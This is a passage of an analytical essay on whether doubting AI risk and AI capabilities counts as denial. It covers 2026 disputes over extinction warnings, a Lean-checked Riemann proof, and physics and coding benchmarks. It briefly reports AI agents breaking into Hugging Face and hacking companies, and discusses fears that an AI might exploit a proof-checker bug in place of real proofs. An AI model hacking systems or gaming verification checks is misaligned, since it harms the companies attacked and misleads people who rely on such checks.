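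Both objections are good, but Stevens sets the bar for denialism too high. His examples include the claims that "AI doesn't exist" and "AI systems never improve". Someone could accept that AI exists and improves, and still reject a well-documented ability whatever the evidence. Mind Matters also has an interest in how people use the word. Its publisher, the Discovery Institute, promotes intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, and critics often accuse the institute of science denial. That's a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make Stevens wrong about Rosenberg.

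### The quarrel of September 2026

By September 2026 people who warned about AI could point to real incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that people inside the industry sincerely believed AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

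In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) accused "a surprisingly large subset" of progressive AI critics of dismissing all this as marketing. Some skeptics on social media had called Coxon's resignation a publicity stunt. Futrelle replied that nobody had explained how Coxon could be advertising the company by attacking it as he resigned.

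Like Yampolskiy, Futrelle calls people deniers for dismissing the danger of AI, but he has evidence that Yampolskiy lacked in 2015. METR's investigators wrote a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and the agents had left tens of thousands of messages. Futrelle overstates how many of the agents took part, but someone who knows of this evidence and still dismisses the attack as marketing comes fairly close to science denial. Doubting Coxon's warning is different. Futrelle also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is an expert's opinion about the future, and by Yampolskiy's 2021 rule a person who rejects it is a skeptic.

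Two days before Futrelle's article appeared, the technology writer Brian Merchant (2026), a progressive critic of the industry, wrote in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI will not exterminate humanity, but that what the big technology companies are really doing is bad enough. He also thought that fear of extinction might help the movement against them. It would be unfair to call him an AI risk denier, because he rejects the danger of extinction but insists that there are others.

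The left was divided over the warnings about AI, so Bregman's "problem of the left" was at most a problem of part of it. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Phillips (2026) disagreed with people who call such warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into threats. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known figures on the American left, had just announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

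The warnings also had opponents on the right. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of promoting a left-wing or "globalist" agenda. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were helping to spread these attacks because they wanted to keep AI unregulated, and that the attacks had influenced politicians and the White House. He conceded that groups warning about AI are well funded too. If Johnston is right, the politicized skepticism that Baum had found only hints of in 2018 had become much more organized. This wouldn't show that the progressive skeptics Futrelle criticized were involved.

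## Are the warnings marketing or a hoax?

People who think AI warnings are manufactured disagree about who is manufacturing them. Many of the industry's critics accuse the companies of using fear to advertise how powerful their products are. President Trump and his allies blame political opponents and well-funded campaigners, who they say want to hold AI back.

### Criti-hype and the marketing thesis

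Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to describe academics, journalists and filmmakers who turn a seller's inflated promises into threats. For example, a company boasts that its advertising software can control what people buy, and a critic warns that the software is destroying free will. Neither has checked whether the software works, and both gain if the public thinks it does, though the critic may be sincere.

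The term "criti-hype" fits only if the seller's claims are inflated, so calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it's wrong. A warning can also be criti-hype one year and accurate a few years later, if the technology improves enough to match its advertising.

According to the marketing thesis, AI companies now make the threats themselves. The writer Brian Phillips (2026) points out that Ford's chief executive doesn't launch a pickup truck by explaining how much deadlier it will make the roads. But AI companies need enormous investments, and Phillips thinks a product powerful enough to destroy humanity attracts more money than one that makes life a bit easier. He jokes that investors needn't worry about the end of the world, because their losses won't matter then. The joke has some logic, since an investor who expects either to make a fortune or to lose the whole stake would lose no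 more money if the world ended.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that people who hear that AI can wipe out civilization will assume it can handle their work emails, and he calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

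The science writer Philip Ball makes the most careful case, which doesn't require anyone to lie, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for the British magazine Prospect. He starts from the fact that warnings of extinction were not new. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026, was a junior researcher repeating what famous people had said for years, so Ball asks why his words made such an impression.

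Ball thinks the industry had spent years preparing people to believe a warning like this, though he allows that they may already have been uneasy about how fast AI was changing. The industry drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, promoted the idea that its leaders were geniuses whose inventions nobody else could understand, and treated technical progress as a law of nature. In this story, calling AI dangerous makes those leaders look good, because only a genius could build something so dangerous. Ball thinks the companies have told the story so well that they now seem to believe it themselves.

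In September, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) had already rejected the idea that the warnings were purely a cynical ploy. He thought Coxon and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger were sincere, but it bothered him that journalists treated them as authorities and that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at a more than 10% chance of extinction. He also shared the worry of Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, that talk of extinction can become a smokescreen for AI's real dangers.

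Ball is right that training AI models doesn't qualify someone to predict the future of civilization. But Yampolskiy used much the same argument, with his example of the cement expert, to discount AI researchers who *weren't* worried. If the argument is good, it counts against both worried and unworried researchers, and doesn't show which of them are right.

*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) also treats the fear of an AI apocalypse as a story that Big Tech tells. It quotes *The AI Con*, which calls "doomers" and "boosters" two sides of the same coin because both think that powerful AI is inevitable and will turn out well if people handle it properly. That description fits some company executives, but not people who want to ban superintelligent AI, because a ban makes sense only if superintelligence isn't inevitable.

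### What happened in September 2026

On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that skeptics had long seen the industry's warnings as a way to make its products seem all-powerful, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

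*I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about six million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. The blogger thinks the difference was that senior people still working at the companies agreed with Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan "clearly on track", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution".

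Doubters grew suspicious because The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. As paddo says, this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it. The timing shows that Coxon planned his announcement, but it isn't evidence that he invented his fears. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for a few months at most, and described the alarm as part of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Some critics had already dismissed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as publicity, and Futrelle's complaint about progressives was partly about that reaction.

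On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve AI so that work on its dangers can keep up. He mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism" for raising such dangers before. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* by the technology blogger Rod Trent (2026). The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that companies could keep training models.

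Technology shares fell on Monday 14 September. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, while the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%. The Nasdaq index, a broader measure of technology shares, fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

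Some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley already thought someone had organized the panic. David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump on AI, had blamed warnings about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week Coxon resigned, Sacks and his fellow podcasters suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation. They linked it to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports both charges and describes how Trump took up the theme on the Monday that shares fell.

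That day Trump wrote a series of posts calling the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He listed it with climate change, the investigation into his links with Russia, and his two impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the call on stage, and told the audience that robots would not take over.

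Two weeks later Trump met Amodei and other AI executives at the White House. By early November he had softened his tone, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, though Bloomberg reported that he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". If AI has bad elements to manage, at least some of the warnings were not a hoax.

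Trump's comparison with climate change doesn't help his case either. People are warming the planet, so if warnings about AI resembled warnings about the climate, that would be a reason to believe them. Gearino (2026), in *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*, noticed that Trump was using the same word, "hoax", for both. But the AI warnings aren't true just because Trump calls both hoaxes, and they need their own evidence.

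A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* makes a similar comparison, calling talk of AI catastrophe "yet another elite boondoggle" that arrived just as climate alarm was going out of fashion. The columnist also thinks artificial general intelligence is a long way off, which would be a reason to expect no catastrophe soon. But the columnist doubts the warnings mainly because of the supposed motives of the people giving them, and people can have selfish motives for saying something true.

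### Comparing the explanations

The critics of the industry and Trump's allies can't both be right about who benefits, because frightening people would be a poor way for a political enemy to damage AI companies if it sells AI, and a poor way for executives to advertise if it ruins their companies. Trump noticed this problem himself. According to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

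Industries do sometimes ask for regulation, though usually because they expect to survive it better than their rivals. In 2009 the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law that put tobacco under the control of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its competitors nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because restrictions on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win customers from Marlboro. So AI executives could be asking for rules as a way to protect their lead. They could also be advertising, or they could mean what they say. These explanations lead to different expectations:

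| | Marketing | Favorable regulation | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays to spread the warning** | Companies, through advertising | Companies, through lobbying | Anyone who shares the fear |
| **Who leaves a job over it** | Nobody who would lose money | Nobody who would lose money | Some people, even at a cost |
| **What AI share prices do** | Rise | Rise for companies the rules protect | Fall, if investors expect a slowdown |
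| **Whether people without a stake agree** | Only if they trust the companies | Only if they trust the companies | Some do for reasons of their own |
| **When the warnings began** | Once there was a product to sell | Once there were rivals to hold back | Possibly long before the company |

Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasize efficiency and helping people start businesses. Other commercials promote using AI to organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. So when companies pay to reach ordinary customers, they mostly sell convenience, the pitch Phillips thought too dull to raise a trillion dollars. This is good evidence against the idea that they use the threat of extinction to sell subscriptions. It doesn't rule out that they use it to impress investors, because a frightening warning can get into the news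 without anyone buying an advertisement.

Sacks is right that some groups that warn about AI are well funded, as Johnston conceded. Some people have tried to connect Coxon's posts to funders of AI safety fellowships, but paddo found those claims thin, though nobody had answered them. Money can help a warning reach more people, but it doesn't show that the warning is a hoax, because donors also give to causes they believe in.

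Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article based on that interview, reports that he had been there for four months and needed to stay for six. Other researchers had resigned over safety after years in the industry, when they probably already owned their shares. Coxon gave up shares that could have been worth a great deal if Anthropic's price rose, which is hard to explain if he was trying to raise that price.

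But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit if talk of extinction raises the value of every AI company. However, he attacked OpenAI too. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to get ahead of its competitors, but worried about what competition would lead it to do later. His resignation is therefore strong evidence of what he believed, but weak evidence of any particular wrongdoing. It also isn't evidence of what Amodei believes, since Amodei stayed.

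AI shares fell on 14 September, which is some evidence that the warnings were not good advertising for AI as a whole. The evidence is limited because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the stock market, so share prices couldn't show how investors thought the warnings had affected the companies that issued them. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) also mentions that oil had passed $108 a barrel and that investors expected higher interest rates, both of which tend to lower share prices.

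On Monday morning, while the chipmakers' shares were falling, Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, explained that these companies spend vast amounts on data centers, and that if AI improves more slowly, they can stop building and collect the profits from what they already have. The chipmakers that sell to them would lose those orders. Investors were therefore reacting to a possible slowdown and not to the chance of extinction, which would be equally bad for all these companies' shares. Luria doubted that the companies were really slowing down, because none had announced a halt to training.

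Several people without a stake agree with the warnings. The week Coxon resigned, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked governments for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI's safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, said on the BBC program *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

It's harder to tell how many of the people warning about AI reached their view independently. Senator Bernie Sanders has no AI company to promote, but he defended his position by saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. If those people were wrong or dishonest, his agreement would add no evidence. Ball's criticism is strong here, because a warning can seem to have many sources when most of them are repeating one another. Hinton's opinion counts for more, since he can judge the technology himself. Ball objects, though,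 that a Nobel prize for work on AI doesn't make Hinton an authority on everything about it.

Warnings about AI began decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the danger. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Ball mentions Bostrom's book and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings to show that Coxon said nothing new. But neither Bostrom nor Hawking worked for an AI company, so these examples fit poorly with the essay's claim that the industry imposed the story.

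Amodei's own concern is also older than his company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he helped write that year, confirms this. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, a much smaller harm than extinction. The paper shows that he thought AI could be dangerous before he had Claude to sell, but not that he was as worried then as he is now.

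A belief that someone has held for years can later help their business. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked companies to pause their most powerful AI projects for six months, and he announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. He had warned about AI for years, so he probably meant what he signed, but a pause would also have given a newcomer like xAI time to catch up.

### A bid for favorable rules

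Companies' requests to governments are a better test of whether they want to protect their lead. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. The company had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling people that it could eventually compete for $30 trillion of business. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown. Trent makes the same point more bluntly, saying that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat".

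Summarizing his article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay selling shares. He is also unimpressed by Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Bank regulators matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can publish a critical review, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model.

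Competing companies risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to slow down together, so AI executives asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse but proposes a way to organize safety talks. The main question is whether companies that sincerely want to make AI safer need an exemption from a law that stops them from dividing up a market. If they could hold the talks without one, asking for it looks more like self-interest.

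This explanation fits the evidence better than the marketing thesis does. It is consistent with the timing of Amodei's proposal, his preference for slowing down over stopping, and the money companies might save. But it doesn't explain why Coxon left before his shares arrived, or why Hubinger, while still at Anthropic, publicly admitted that the company had no plan clearly on track. Such an admission invites strict rules, which a leading company would want to avoid.

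The hoax claim has the least support. A hoax requires people who know that the danger isn't real, and neither Trump nor Sacks has identified anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who privately believes that. The marketing claim also fails if it means that the companies made up the danger to sell their products. Nothing here rules out a milder version, in which people who feared AI founded a company, hired others who shared their fears, and then discovered that those fears impressed investors. Amodei may also be sincerely worried about AI and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic. None of this settles how dangerous AI is, because people's motives for warning about it don't determine whether they are right.

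### The comparison with Exxon

Robinson Meyer, the executive editor of the climate news site Heatmap News, compares AI companies with the oil company Exxon in the site's article *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a vast company whose product the whole economy seems to need, and a Republican president who wants Americans to have as much of it as they like. Then one of the company's researchers becomes convinced that the product could cause a catastrophe and tries to warn the executives.

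Meyer's description could fit Anthropic in 2026, but it also describes Exxon around 1980. Exxon's scientists concluded that burning more and more fossil fuel would warm the planet, with "potentially catastrophic" effects. They told the company's executives, and a senior scientist warned that people had only five to ten years before they might face hard choices about energy. The company later promoted doubt in public.

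Exxon and Anthropic both continued to sell a product that their own researchers thought could do enormous harm. The most obvious difference is that Exxon hid its fears, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes his under his own name. A government that wants to regulate AI can therefore quote Amodei on the danger, whereas governments that wanted to regulate oil in the 1990s had to argue with the industry about whether there was a problem.

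The difference between AI companies and Exxon may be smaller than it seems. Coxon said that AI executives express fear in private but choose words that "sound sensible" with the press. If so, they publicly understate the danger of AI, whereas Exxon denied the danger of climate change. Outsiders can't easily check this because the conversations were private, but Hubinger and other colleagues supported Coxon's general account.

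The companies' excuses for carrying on are different too. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic think they must build powerful AI themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. An oil company could also say that somebody else would drill if it didn't, but a barrel of oil gives off the same carbon dioxide whoever pumps it, so a conscientious company doesn't help the climate by getting there first. Amodei argues that the danger of an AI model depends on how carefully its developer trains and tests it. If he is right, it matters who builds the model, and Anthropic has an excuse that Exxon never had. But the excuse holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and its success doesn't make them rush.

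Exxon's executives had less reason to doubt the warnings than Anthropic's do, because the evidence was better. Exxon's scientists relied on the physics of carbon dioxide, and the planet has since warmed much as they expected. Hubinger's 10% estimate is a personal judgment about something that has never happened.

In Meyer's comparison, Anthropic is the oil industry and Coxon is one of the scientists. The roles are much less clear when Futrelle and others compare people who dismiss AI's dangers with climate deniers. Oil companies paid to spread doubt because they would lose money if people believed the scientists. The best-known AI companies don't fit the oil companies' role, because they are helping to spread the warnings.

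Chipmakers fit the comparison with tobacco and oil companies better. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone who builds advanced AI, and its shares fell as soon as investors thought its customers might slow down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage with Trump when Trump called the danger a hoax. This shows only that Nvidia had a reason to want people to be calm. Nobody has produced evidence that it paid to spread doubt, as tobacco and oil companies did.

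Trump thinks global warming and the danger from AI are both invented, so in his version no industry is hiding a harm, and the villains are the people giving the warnings. The marketing thesis does blame an industry, but it accuses AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their product to raise their value, whereas Exxon played down the danger of oil.

Exxon gained time from denial and public doubt. A public warning could also gain time for AI companies if it persuades governments that the people in charge are already being careful. This is why Karpf's complaint about METR matters. If governments accept voluntary monitoring in place of laws with penalties, AI companies will have gained much of the same advantage through openness.

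## Is it denial to doubt what AI can already do?

We can find out whether AI can prove a theorem or fix a bug by testing it, but not by examining people's motives for praising it or warning about it. Some tests require much less trust than others. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check a proof that an AI system has written, while the best evidence about AI's effect on a company is usually in that company's private records. This difference matters because doubt counts as denial only when the finding is well established and independent people can check the evidence.

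### A proof that outsiders can check

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann thought that all its other zeros lay on a single line. In symbols, the Riemann hypothesis is that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2,

where Re(s) is the real part of the complex number s. If this is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

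On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, rather than a paper. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. It was therefore reasonable to doubt the news that morning.

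Lean lets people check a proof without trusting its author. An ordinary mathematics paper leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to justify every step from the basic rules of logic and a few axioms. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that authors can save work by citing Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that have already passed this check. Writing such proofs by hand is still very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

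A proof can pass Lean's check and still mislead people, for example if it proves something other than what its author says. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

- **Does the formal statement mean what it should?** Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false.
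- **Does the code compile?** Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He refused to vouch for it until the company lent him a bigger machine.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.
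- **Is the proof valid?** The kernel is a program, so it may contain bugs that let a false proof through.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a Lean community blog post by the developers of Lean and Mathlib, answered yes to all four questions one day after Alpöge's announcement. Mathlib already contained the formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

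One of those checkers was a response to worries about the kernel. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI agent attempt this unless asked to. He wrote the checker anyway, and it comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem.

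Nobody has to trust Anthropic to accept the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the whole proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, with instructions for checking it. The fastest check takes less than four minutes on a powerful machine. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the commands are public and anyone can run them without Claude.

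The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true without requiring anyone to understand the proof, and so far hardly anyone does. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the original and a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines. He is writing an explanation for human readers, with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove, although the Lean code does.

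Someone meets all four conditions for denial if they know about these checks, still call the proof fake, and can't name any further check that would settle the matter. But the checks don't show how much of the proof Claude found without Alpöge's guidance, or how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. Outsiders have to rely on Alpöge and Anthropic for that information.

Other evidence shows that this proof wasn't a lucky exception. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), published in October, said that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Its main purpose was to warn against a rush to translate all of mathematics into code, so Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues had no wish to advertise AI.

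### Physics problems with unpublished answers

Most of what AI does can't be checked that thoroughly, so testers often use questions with known answers. Questions with unpublished answers are more useful, because a model may have seen a published answer during training.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 problems from current research in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Specialists supplied the problems, and nobody had published the answers. Without AI, a world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighboring fields would need much longer. Nearly every answer is a number, or a list of numbers, that is hard to guess. The agents could write and run programs, but they got no hints.

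GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, for an average of under $3 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. One of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, so it's unlikely that the test was designed to favor OpenAI. At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found that their own solutions had errors and Astra was right in every case.

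The weaker models made mistakes that a specialist would notice. For example, one problem adapts a published calculation about a five-dimensional universe to four dimensions, and Gemini used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each set of conditions. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, a score of 49 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their answers, so the researchers can't rule out that information leaked to a model. But a leak would have to affect most of the problems to explain a score this high. Others can download the problems and repeat the test.

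These were calculations with definite answers, and most of them extended known methods to new cases. Physicists also have to choose which questions are worth asking. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are poor at this, and at switching to a simpler problem when they get stuck. They say this impression comes from their own experience and conversations, which are much weaker evidence than the test scores.

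Another test from the same month gave lower results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics, then work out what would follow if the conditions changed. The models solved 49% to 68% of the problems based on published results and, without outside material, 19% to 74% of the changed problems. The two tests used different problems and marking schemes, so they don't contradict each other. Whether AI "can do physics" depends on the model and the kind of problem.

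### How coding benchmarks go wrong

For about a year and a half, AI companies used a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. One, for instance, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

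That makes about 82 of the 500 problems faulty. A model that solved every fair problem and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. So a skeptic who took the remaining 19% as proof of AI's limits would mostly have been citing mistakes in the test.

OpenAI also found a fault that made models look better than they were. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. The projects' code is public, and the models had evidently seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. Because the faulty tests lowered scores while the leaked answers raised them, nobody could tell what a small improvement meant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark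 "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The maintainers of a software project may not want a fix even if it is correct. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that takes this into account. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality.

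Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and the requirements stricter. Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version, but the model hadn't become worse at programming. The score includes points for quality, so it isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has no obvious interest in making such agents look bad. It says models still struggle to work out what users want when the instructions are incomplete. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program without mentioning that a similar part has the same bug. A careful programmer would fix both parts, but a model may fix only the one reported.

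### More code, but how much more software?

Employers and customers care more about what happens when people use AI at work. This is harder to measure, and the studies disagree.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. By April 2026 the average had more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer to 44.3.

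AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and allowed for changes among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people gain experience.

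The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes either, but that is less reassuring than it seems, because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than to an average.

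*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

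A simple calculation shows how so much extra code can lead to so few extra releases. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of producing a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, so a team can produce about 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI is a poor substitute for this human effort. They also looked at four large app stores, and found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in how much people used apps overall.

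METR's 2025 trial, the source of the claim that AI makes programmers 19% slower, had a stronger design but far fewer participants. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust any estimate of AI's benefits, including an enthusiast's, that is based on how fast the work feels.

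METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which would make it look less useful than it was. In early 2026 METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that this experiment couldn't show by how much.

AI's help may also matter less when the work is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that those models couldn't turn a beginner into a competent laboratory biologist. But a trial this size can miss a modest benefit, and it can't show what the models of late 2026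 would do.

### "It can't do basic tasks"

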